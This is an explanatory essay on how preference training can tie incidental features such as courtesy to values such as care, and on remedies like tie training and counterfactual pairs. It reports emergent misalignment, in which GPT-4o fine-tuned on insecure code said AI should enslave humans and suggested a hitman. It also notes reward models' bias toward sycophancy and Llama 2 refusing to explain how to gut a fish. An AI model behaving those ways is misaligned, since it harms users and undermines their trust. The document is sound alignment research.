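This does no harm on pairs like those in training. But if the better response in new pairs is usually the less courteous one, so that its lead on courtesy is −0.3, the model's average margin in favour of the better response (β θ·μ) falls from 0.35 to 0.19. Optimising against the score can also go wrong. If a unit of courtesy takes less than 40% as much effort to produce as a unit of care, the easiest way for an optimiser to raise the score is to add only courtesy.

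Moya and colleagues name two sources of unwanted weight. Mean bias occurs when preferred and rejected responses differ on the correlate on average, so that μs is not zero. Leakage occurs when differences in the correlate covary with differences in the target, so that Σsc is not zero. In the example, mean bias contributes 0.4 to courtesy's weight and leakage contributes −0.267. Leakage alone would make the model penalise courtesy, although the term suggests that care's weight spills over into courtesy.

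The theorem is that if either source is present, the trained model generically puts some weight on the correlate. More pairs of the same kind don't fix this, because they only make the estimates of the same μ and Σ more precise.

### What happens when the labels follow the target alone

"Generically" has a technical meaning here: the exceptions have measure zero, in the way that a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.2. The unwanted weight vanishes when the two sources cancel, which happens when

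μs = Σsc Σcc⁻¹ μc

In the example, this means a lead on courtesy of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 instead of 0.3. Ideal labels produce an exact match, so the case matters even though it may sound like an unlikely coincidence.

Suppose the person labelling the pairs cares only about care, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy choices. Put each pair in random order, and let d be the first response's lead on care. The labeller picks the first response with probability σ(a × d), where a measures how decisive the labeller is. For small leads, this means that picking the first response is more likely than picking the second by a × d/2. Averaging over the pairs gives

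μc = (a/2) Σcc and μs = (a/2) Σsc

which meets the condition. With a = 0.8, the leads are 0.4 on care and 0.2 on courtesy. The preferred responses are more courteous only because they are more caring, and the weight on care already accounts for that.

This doesn't depend much on the approximation. The condition holds exactly if the feature differences follow a joint normal distribution. Without any approximation, the minimum of the DPO loss puts no weight on courtesy under any distribution where care and courtesy aren't perfectly correlated, because the model can learn the rule behind the labels and no other rule predicts them better.

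So the exception includes the case that the theorem seems to be about. Moya and colleagues assume that changing only the incidental features would not change anyone's preference. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), also assumes that preferences depend only on the target features. With Bradley–Terry labels, that assumption leads to the exception. The word "generically" is justified only if μ and Σ can vary independently, which they can't do if a Bradley–Terry labeller with such preferences produced the data.

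The 0.3 in the example could come from labellers who reward courtesy for its own sake. If they give courtesy 40% as much weight as care, the leads are 0.4 and 0.3, and the model learns the same 40%. It has learned the labellers' standards accurately, and courtesy counts as incidental only because the labellers or the developers meant something else. This makes the theorem less surprising, but the problem is no less likely, because labellers do reward features that nobody meant them to. Moya and colleagues cite earlier findings that preference-trained models favour long answers and agree with users too readily.

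A model trained on ideal labels can also learn to rely on a correlate if its measure of the target is noisy. Suppose half the variance in its measure of care is noise. Courtesy, which correlates with care, then adds information about care, so training gives weight to courtesy even though the labeller ignored it.

| Case | Lead on care | Lead on courtesy | Weight on care | Weight on courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
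| Labellers also reward courtesy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Labellers reward care alone | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Care alone, but the model's measure of care is half noise | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.114 |
| Preferred responses are no more courteous | 0.4 | 0 | 0.533 | −0.267 |

The noisy case is probably the most important one for values, because courtesy is usually easier to read from a text than care is. Relying on courtesy amounts to bundling only if the model still gives it weight when the facts about care are plain. A model that gives courtesy a fixed weight does this. A neural network could learn to use courtesy only when it has little other evidence, but nothing guarantees that it will.

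Stopping training early can also leave some weight on courtesy. The first training step moves the weights in proportion to μ, so courtesy gains weight immediately. With leads of 0.4 and 0.2, its weight rises to about 0.08 before falling back towards zero.

Moya and colleagues ran two linear experiments in which the labels depended only on the target features, and the correlates kept some influence in both. In one, the weight on the correlates rose above the predicted value, then drifted down, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. In the other, the researchers reversed the correlations after training, and accuracy levelled off just below chance, even with 50,000 training pairs. They had limited the overall size of the weights, which can leave some weight on a correlate, but it isn't clear that this explains such a large drop.

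### What happened in trained networks

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to neural networks, so Moya and colleagues tested one. Each artificial response had a hidden level of quality, and the labels depended on quality alone. Ten target features recorded quality with noise of 1.0. Another ten features and a single "shortcut" feature were incidental but correlated with quality. The shortcut had noise of only 0.15. A fixed random network mixed all the features before the model received them, so the model had no separate input for each one.

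The model trained on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs, and then the incidental correlations were reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% however many pairs it had trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. This means it chose the worse response about three times in four.

This is strong evidence that more of the same data doesn't remove a correlate that is easier to detect than the target. But in this setup the shortcut predicted quality better than the target features did, so a model trained to predict the labels would do better by using it. The experiment is an extreme form of the noisy case in the table.

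Moya and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model by current standards, on 5,000 choices between two hotels. The right choice depended on things like price, distance and star rating. In training, better hotels also had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more employees, with a correlation strength of 0.99. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar pairs, 74% when these extra features were unrelated to quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. It had evidently learned something about what makes a hotel good, since 64% is better than guessing, but it had learned to go by lobbies as well. (They also tried adding ties to the training data, which helped.)

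The evidence from larger models is more mixed. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine data sets with deliberate flaws. In one, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date, and in another, the correct solutions to arithmetic problems contained a word such as "number" or "in". The flaw affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained 162 models in all, using three methods: DPO, a related method called KTO, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the good answers.

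The models often, but not always, did worse with 90% than with 10%. Accuracy fell sharply when nearly all the approved answers in a reading task were "no answer". On the arithmetic problems, it generally stayed about the same or rose slightly under the two preference methods, DPO and KTO. These methods did better than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic, but worse on most of the reading tasks.

These results count against the idea that a model picks up every correlate in its training data and performs worse as a result. They are less reassuring about bundling, because Shuieh and colleagues measured only whether the answers were right. A model that had learned to put a pointless date in every answer would still get a perfect score if the rest was correct. The date would matter only if something rewarded the model for dates and it could get that reward without answering the question.

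### How a wrong concept leads to a wrong inference about values

A faulty concept can also mislead a machine about what people want. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. One of their examples is an adult and a young child dividing juice. The child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. Both may want equal shares and still disagree about which division is fair.

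An earlier paper, by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, works out a related problem for inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a machine watches what a person does and infers what the person finds rewarding:

P(rewards | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | rewards) × P(rewards)

To calculate how likely the behaviour is, the machine usually assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the situation.

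Suppose that Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A machine that assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food. The remedy that Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues propose is to infer her rewards and her picture of the situation together:

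P(rewards, picture | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | rewards, picture) × P(rewards, picture)

The comparison of the two methods used simple grid mazes. In the hardest case, a simulated person who hadn't noticed the shortcuts could reach the preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The usual method inferred with confidence that the person preferred the other goal, while the joint method inferred the correct one. Of 100 human participants who watched the same routes, 70% identified the preferred goal in this case, and at least 98% did so in each of the three easier cases.

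They also give a limit on how much performance the machine can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the situation:

γ × (largest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between the two pictures)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the future counts. With γ = 0.9, the factor in front of the reward and the mismatch is 90, and with γ = 0.99 it is 9,900. This is a ceiling, so it shows that a small mismatch could be very costly when the future matters a lot, not that it usually is.

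In these mazes, the machine's picture was accurate and the person's was incomplete. With bundling, the fault is in the machine's concept, but it can produce the same kind of mistake. Suppose a woman keeps going back to a gruff doctor who takes her symptoms seriously, and avoids a charming one who doesn't. A machine whose concept of care is mostly courtesy will rate the charming doctor as more caring and infer that care matters little to her. Each further visit will make it more confident. Joint inference could correct the mistake only if the machine's hypotheses included a concept of care without courtesy. In the mazes, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues supplied the alternatives by hand, and they acknowledge that real situations have far too many features for that.

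## The view that broad experience removes them

Children hear words in kitchens, gardens and shops, and language models are trained on text of almost every sort. A correlate that holds in one setting often fails in another, so a learner with varied enough experience might drop it without anyone pointing it out. Some researchers give a second reason for optimism, which is that some concepts fit the world better than others, so any good learner will end up with roughly the same ones.

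### The size principle

In 2007 the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a model of how a child can learn a word from three examples and no corrections. The learner considers several hypotheses about the word's extension and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | examples) ∝ P(examples | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The model assumes that a speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers. If hypothesis h covers |h| things, each of them has a 1/|h| chance of being the next example, so n examples have the likelihood

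(1/|h|)^n

as long as h covers them all. If h leaves one out, the likelihood is zero. Of the hypotheses that fit, the smallest therefore gets the most support, and its lead grows with every example. This is the size principle.

Suppose "dogs" covers 100 things and "dalmatians" covers 10.

| Examples | Likelihood under "dalmatians" | Likelihood under "dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| one dalmatian | 1/10 | 1/100 |
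| three dalmatians | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| two dalmatians and a poodle | 0 | 1/1,000,000 |

Three dalmatians favour the narrow meaning by 1,000 to 1, because a speaker who meant dogs in general would be unlikely to pick three dalmatians. The prior matters too. If the child starts by thinking a new word is 20 times as likely to mean "dog" as "dalmatian", then "dog" is still ahead by 2 to 1 after one dalmatian, but "dalmatian" is ahead by 50 to 1 after three.

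This lets a child narrow a word's meaning without negative evidence. The idea that "dog" also covers cows becomes less credible each time someone names a dog, because none of the examples is a cow. Variety also helps, since a single poodle shows that spots are not part of the meaning.

But the same arithmetic can put an incidental correlate into a concept. Suppose there are 100 kind acts, half of them polite, and the learner's stories describe only the polite ones. Each story favours "kind and polite" over "kind" by 2 to 1, so ten stories favour it by 1,024 to 1. More stories of this sort make the learner more confident of the wrong answer, whereas in preference training more data of the same sort merely fails to help. The learner's mistake is to assume that the stories are a random sample of kind acts.

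A single gruff benefactor called kind would rule out "kind and polite" if people never misused words, but a learner has to allow for mistakes. Suppose it expects 1% of uses to be mistakes, and a mistake could apply the word to any of 1,000 acts. Each exception then favours "kind" by about 1,000 to 1, while each polite story favours "kind and polite" by 2 to 1. Exceptions have to make up about 9% of the stories before "kind" becomes the more probable meaning. If they make up only 2%, the learner treats them as mistakes.

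A more flexible learner does better because it can also consider the hypothesis that "kind" covers all kind acts, but 98% of the kind acts in stories are polite. After a hundred stories with two exceptions, the evidence favors this hypothesis over "kind and polite" by about 200 to 1, and the ratio grows with more stories in the same proportions. So rare exceptions can be enough to remove politeness from the concept, but only for a learner that can separate what the word means from what people tend to write about.

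### Whether people follow it

Xu and Tenenbaum showed adults and preschool children one or three examples of a new word. People often extended the word to other dogs after seeing one dalmatian, but mostly kept it for dalmatians after seeing three. In a second paper that year, they varied who chose the examples. Learners kept the word narrow when a teacher had picked three similar objects, but extended it more widely when the learners had picked two of the three themselves. This fits the model, because objects that the learner picks are not a random sample of what the word covers.

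In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues found that adults narrowed the word's meaning when they saw the examples together, but not when they saw them one at a time, even with six examples. They concluded that the narrowing came from attention, memory and visual comparison. In 2018 Molly Lewis and Michael Frank published 12 experiments with 600 people. They reproduced both results and traced the difference to the order of the trials rather than the timing of the examples.

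The model has done worse with children. It predicts that children who know more about the categories will narrow a word's meaning more after several similar examples. In 2015 Gavin Jenkins and colleagues found the opposite in three- to five-year-olds. The narrowing seems real, but it is much less clear that children do it by anything like Bayes' rule.

### Natural abstractions

The size principle takes the list of hypotheses as given. If "dog" and "kind" are on the list and odd mixtures are not, learning is easy. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the world supplies such a list.

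A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox, one needs only its angle. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) treats this as typical, and divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
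- Convergence: a wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.

If this hypothesis is right, broad experience removes many incidental correlates. The cloudy sky in the tank photographs doesn't predict tanks anywhere else, so a learner that has to predict many things in many places has no use for it. But politeness does help with prediction, so the hypothesis has to explain why a learner would keep it separate from kindness.

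Wentworth would answer, as in the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. On this view, no natural concept is almost but not quite "snow", which would explain how one person can learn another's word from a few examples. This is a good argument against small distortions. But "kind", "polite" and "pleasant" could all be natural abstractions, and discreteness doesn't determine which of them a learner attaches to the word "kind".

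One commenter finds the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, because human ideas of justice depend partly on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Another points to traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, but it need not exist. If people with the same brains, crossing the same sea, can form such different concepts, the strong form of the hypothesis looks doubtful for concepts that depend on human purposes. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* similarly predicts that advanced AI will share our perceptual concepts, such as dogs and tables, but develop its own theoretical and specialised ones.

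### What the theorem on natural latents guarantees

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which one learner's concept is sure to translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Both variables satisfy mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of either variable. Alice's variable also satisfies redundancy if either observation alone determines it. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are observations of two well-separated parts of a gas in equilibrium, the gas's temperature meets both conditions.

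The theorem is that Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers if and only if hers satisfies both conditions. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use X₁ as his hidden variable, which trivially satisfies mediation, and X₁ alone would then have to determine Alice's variable. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

This result is strong, but it still allows bundling. Let X₁ and X₂ be two long stretches of someone's life. The person's kindness and manners both show in each stretch, so a variable that makes the two stretches independent must encode both traits. Alice might store one number for kindness and one for politeness, while Bob stores their sum and difference. Each can calculate the other's numbers exactly, so the translation is perfect. But a developer who finds Bob's sum and labels it "kindness" has picked out a concept that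 combines kindness with politeness.

### Alignment by default

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) applies the hypothesis to human values. Neural networks trained to predict often have a simple representation of a concept like "tree", such as a single neuron or a direction in their activations, whereas a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains trees but has no simple representation of them. Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction will develop a similarly simple representation of human values.

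The second step is to train on feedback about what people want. This feedback is always an imperfect proxy, because raters have habits such as favouring polite answers. But a model that already represents human values can score well by using that representation, and may never learn to model the raters' habits, even though doing so would score higher. The data has to be good enough to identify the values but too noisy for the model to learn the habits. Wentworth says there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions, and estimates a 10–20% chance of success if the first step works, or about 10% overall.

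On this account, more and cleaner feedback could do harm by teaching the model exactly what raters reward. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a model learned the labellers' 40% weight on courtesy. The 70% figure is harder to assess. The tree example shows that prediction can produce simple representations of objects, but human values are a property of people, and Wentworth is less sure that the argument applies to values.

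### Whether different models arrive at the same concepts

If models with different designs and training data develop the same concepts, those concepts are unlikely to come from accidents of any one data set. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening. It reports that as vision and language models grow, the ways they measure the distance between items become more similar, and it suggests that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

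One of their tests used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten other captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. The score was the share of neighbours that matched.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that part of the apparent convergence comes from model size. Wider models score higher on some similarity measures even when their activations are unrelated, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairings between pictures and captions and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation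 between language ability and agreement on neighbours stayed near 0.85.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the agreement extends beyond the local level. The researchers linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible network, then compared which pairs were linked directly. More capable models agreed more on the links, but the trend flattened as the test required closer agreement on the distances.

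The neighbour test is also coarser than it looks. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so two models can pick the same neighbours simply because the collection contains nothing more similar. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so agreement is possible on the enlarged test. When the neighbourhood stayed at 1% of the collection, agreement between pictures and text held up. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

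Kind and polite people are close together in any coarse representation, so a test for bundling needs to check finer details, such as whether a gruff benefactor is closer to a courteous benefactor or to a rude villain. None of these tests does this. In another of Koepke and colleagues' comparisons, six language models ordered the captions within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But language models read much of the same text, so they could agree because they share its incidental correlates, as two models would if both learned the same wrong concept of "kind" from the storybooks.

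Other recent work supports this caution:

- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that models' activations are more alike on problems they collectively fail than on those they collectively solve, with CKA scores of 0.897 and 0.830.
- *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models detect a shared meaning behind different wording, and found a robust signal in only one of four.
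- *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the issue to Fodor's disjunction problem, arguing that some of the apparent convergence may come from spurious correlations.

### Emergent misalignment

Other evidence comes from changing one part of a model's behavior and seeing what else changes. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer consisted only of code with a security hole, with no warning to the user. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

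It also began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. Another copy of GPT-4o judged 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions to be misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

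Three comparison models did not change in this way. One was trained on secure code, and another on examples of complying with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the users had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The code's effect therefore depended on whether users had requested it, which suggests that the apparent intent behind providing it matters.

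The 6,000 examples all involve code, but their narrow range is not evidence of a narrow meaning. The researchers chose the requests, and this kind of training teaches a model what to answer to a given request. The size principle, which would otherwise favor a lesson about code alone, therefore doesn't apply, just as it didn't for the learners who picked their own examples. "Harm users in code" and "harm users" fit the data equally well, and the model's own biases determine which one it learns.

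Some readers take the result as a sign that models have one general concept of good conduct, which training can turn up or down. Follow-up studies that Betley and colleagues summarise give this some support. One found a direction for misalignment in a model's activations, and removing it reduced the bad behaviour. Another found that a little further training on harmless examples helped, even when the examples came from a different field. If good conduct spreads as easily as bad, developers may not have to teach each virtue separately.

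The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, considers this only slightly good news. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a reply from If Anyone Builds It, MIRI doubts that the direction would still point to goodness if a superintelligence pursued it as far as possible. The direction might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. MIRI also mentions that Llama 2, an older model, refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. Its concept of harm seems to have included violent-sounding words. MIRI also objects that a model can have a concept of goodness without being moved by it. If light training can turn a model from virtue to vice, the model evidently has the concept, but the concept does not reliably control what the model does.

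Emergent misalignment could also result from bundling. Sloppy code and murderous advice are bad in different ways, and a model that treats them as one thing resembles the toddlers who said "bad" both for spilling and for touching forbidden things. Experiments on "value entanglement" test directly for such mixing. When the user had requested the code, the misconduct did not spread, even though the code was just as faulty. This result counts against the simplest version of the idea. Hiding a security hole from someone who trusts you is already a moral wrong, so the misconduct may have spread from one moral wrong to others.

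A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but they harmed nobody. The trained model still gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training data. Training on numbers from a model without the evil instruction had almost no effect. This looks more like the effect of an incidental correlate, although the sequences may have carried other traces of the instruction.

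Both results could also occur if the model infers what sort of character it is playing. In ordinary text, someone who sabotages a colleague's code or is fond of 666 is more likely than most people to say other unpleasant things. One follow-up study found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger during training on insecure code and was then active in unrelated conversations. A model could have separate concepts of carelessness, cruelty and dishonesty, and still display all three because they tend to occur in the same characters. In that case its concepts would be sound, and the correlate would be in how it represents the speaker. Broader experience would not remove this link, because the model learns it from the same novels and forums from which it learns about people.

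## The view that contrasting examples can remove them

Novels contain few characters who are generous but gruff, or dishonest but polite, and preference data may contain few replies that are caring but brusque. On this view, developers should write the missing cases themselves rather than rely on broad experience to supply enough of them.

Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) tested an early version of this idea in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*. They used pairs of examples that barely differ but have different labels, and trained a classifier to change its answer along the direction that separates the two examples. They found such pairs in existing image and language data sets, and classifiers trained this way did better on test data that differed from the training data.

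Preference training can use several kinds of contrast. Take replies to someone who has just lost a job:

| Pair | One reply | The other reply | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality pair | caring and brusque | uncaring and brusque | the caring one is better |
| Aimed pair | caring and brusque | uncaring and courteous | the caring one is better |
| Tie | caring and courteous | caring and brusque | equally good |

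The score used for the storybooks is w × k + (1 − w) × p. An ordinary pair fits any w, because the better reply is also the more courteous one. The quality pair rules out only w = 0. The aimed pair requires w > ½, and the tie requires w = 1.

### Counterfactual augmentation

Before correcting a reward model, developers need to know which features it wrongly rewards. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for biases toward five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (being too ready to agree with the user) and vagueness.

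For each habit, they had a language model rewrite a reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to take the feature out again. They compared the two rewrites with each other and left the original aside, because rewriting changes a text in other ways too, and both rewrites show those changes. Three people then voted on each of 100 pairs per habit. This gave two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version.
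- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of the three people.

The ideal skew is whatever people's own rate is, since a list is sometimes the better way to answer.

Four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges all showed some of these habits. On average, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The general-purpose models preferred the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Models also preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people mostly agreed with them, so list formatting may not have been an incidental correlate in these pairs.

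The training data leaned the same way, but only slightly in some cases. When only one of two responses had the feature, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time and the one with a list 65.5% of the time. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models had amplified small imbalances in their data.

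To correct this, they took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the chosen response as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on a general benchmark. Most of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1), while length improved by only 3.4 points. Miscalibration rose for two habits, lists (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%).

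*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* explains this as overcorrection. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic replies less often, so there was no excess to remove. With 100 pairs per habit, a rise of four or five points is only four or five pairs for each model, so some of it could be chance. But overcorrection is likely because the feature always appears in the rejected reply of the new pairs, so a model can keep lowering its loss by penalising the feature more.

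### Causal rubrics

Counterfactual augmentation needs a list of bad habits, and any habit missing from the list goes uncorrected. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start instead from a list of what ought to matter. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance.
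2. It rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one attribute at a time. These are quality pairs, and the better version wins.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

The third step compares answers that are all irrelevant to the question. Two answers about tax law are equally useless to someone who wants to poach an egg, however long or polished one of them is. If a reward model still scores the longer one higher, it is rewarding length rather than content. This method doesn't require anyone to name the feature, or to rewrite an answer's style and risk changing its substance.

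Every version trained with ties did better than a version trained with quality pairs alone, which suggests that what a model learns from ties between irrelevant answers carries over, at least in part, to relevant ones. Without this carryover, a model could be indifferent between irrelevant answers but still prefer long ones when the answers are relevant.

On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, a model based on Gemma-2-9B scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with a rival augmentation method and 87.8% with Crome. On the safety questions the scores were 77.5%, 74.7% and 87.1%. Crome also did best on 21 of 23 tests that altered the text in ways that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code, but on a set of difficult chat comparisons it was about three points behind the rival method in two of the six setups.

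Srivastava and colleagues also tested mild optimisation by having a language model write several answers to each prompt and taking the one each reward model scored highest. With more answers, it is more likely that one will score well because of a flaw in the reward model. With four answers, Crome's selection won 28% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model's and lost 14%. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The rest were ties. This is encouraging, although the judge was GPT-4, and language models have their own biases as judges.

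The first two steps matter a lot for a concept like care. If the language model that rewrites the answers has a concept of care that includes courtesy, its more caring versions will also be more courteous, and the quality pairs will repeat the original problem.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues, whose theorem shows how preference training can put weight on incidental correlates, propose a remedy that adds only ties to the ordinary data. Developers pick a winner for each tie at random. The training method doesn't change.

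Random labels can teach a model because the loss is convex. Suppose a model scores the courteous reply in a tie two points above the brusque one. Compared with scoring them equally, this raises the loss when the label favors the brusque reply by more than it lowers the loss when the label favors the courteous one. Random labels therefore push the two scores together on average.

| | Loss if the courteous reply wins | Loss if the brusque reply wins | Average |
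|---|---|---|---|
| Model prefers the courteous reply by 2 points | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| Model is indifferent | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Since either reply is equally likely to be labeled the better one, the model does best by giving both the same score. The two replies are equally caring, so the weight on care doesn't affect the difference in their scores. Training can shrink that difference only by reducing the weight on courtesy, or on whatever else differs between them.

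The earlier example shows how much this helps. The average products were Σcc = Σss = 1 and Σcs = 0.5, and the preferred responses led by 0.4 on care and 0.3 on courtesy. Now let a quarter of the data be ties in which courtesy varies widely, with a variance of 3. Random labels make the average lead in the ties zero, so both leads shrink to three-quarters of their old values. The same happens to Σcc and Σcs, but Σss becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. In units of 2/β, the equations are

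0.75 θc + 0.375 θs = 0.3

0.375 θc + 1.5 θs = 0.225

and the solution is θc = 0.371 and θs = 0.057. The weight on courtesy has fallen from 0.133 to 0.057. The weight on care has risen from 0.333 to 0.371, because care now gets some of the credit that used to go to courtesy. On ordinary pairs, the model's average margin in favour of the better response drops slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33. On pairs where the better response is the less courteous one, it rises from 0.19 to 0.26.

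Ties also bring a wrongly negative weight closer to zero. If the preferred responses are no more courteous than the rejected ones, ordinary training gives courtesy a weight of −0.267, and adding the same ties changes it to −0.114.

The ties are less worthwhile when the model can't measure care reliably. In the earlier case where half the variance in its measure of care was noise, the ties reduce courtesy's weight from 0.114 to 0.060, but they also reduce care's weight from 0.171 to 0.158 and the average margin on ordinary pairs by about a sixth. Courtesy was useful evidence in that case, and the ties trained the model to ignore some of it. Whether they are worth using depends on how many polite swindlers the model will encounter.

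Moya and colleagues tested ties on the hotel task, in which Llama-3.2-1B had learned to judge hotels partly by their lobbies. They chose hotels that were nearly equal in quality but very different in the irrelevant features.

| Training | Correlations as in training | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

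Ties with less contrast in the irrelevant features helped less (82% and 77% in the last two columns), so the improvement probably didn't come just from having more data.

The model trained with ties did better with the correlations reversed than with them removed, which seems odd. One explanation is that it still gave the irrelevant features a little weight. When the correlations are reversed, lobby size always counts against the right hotel, but only in proportion to how much better that hotel is, so a small weight on lobby size never outweighs the real difference. When lobby size is random, that weight sometimes does outweigh it. If this explanation is right, the ties greatly reduced the bundling but did not eliminate it.

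Making a quarter of the data ties raised the artificial network's accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%. The ties had little visible effect in small training sets, because most of the error there comes from not having learned the task yet, and ties don't help with that.

### Ties compared with aimed pairs

Aimed pairs have a stronger effect. The table below adds them to the same example. In each aimed pair, the better response has its usual lead on care but is behind on courtesy by √3, which gives the same variance of 3.

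| Added to the data | Weight on care | Weight on courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| ties, a quarter of the total | 0.371 | 0.057 |
| ties, half of the total | 0.387 | 0.027 |
| aimed pairs, 6.4% of the total | 0.400 | 0 |
| aimed pairs, a quarter of the total | 0.440 | −0.198 |

A few aimed pairs remove the unwanted weight completely, and somewhat more make the model penalize courtesy. To choose the right number, developers would have to know how large the unwanted weight was at the start. Adding too many ties can't cause this overcorrection, because the loss on a tie is lowest when the model is indifferent between the two responses. Overcorrection from aimed pairs fits the results for lists and sycophancy in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where all the added pairs were aimed.

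Aimed pairs also work only on features that someone has named. Two replies of equal quality will usually differ in length, tone, formatting and features nobody has thought of, so in principle ties reduce the weight on all of them at once. This is the best argument for using ties to teach values, because nobody has a complete list of what accompanies kindness in text, but it is also the least tested. In the hotel experiment, the researchers knew which features were irrelevant and picked ties that differed in them. Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties systematically on a large scale as an open problem. It is also hard to judge whether two replies are equally kind without being swayed by how polite they are.

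### Choosing which ties to use

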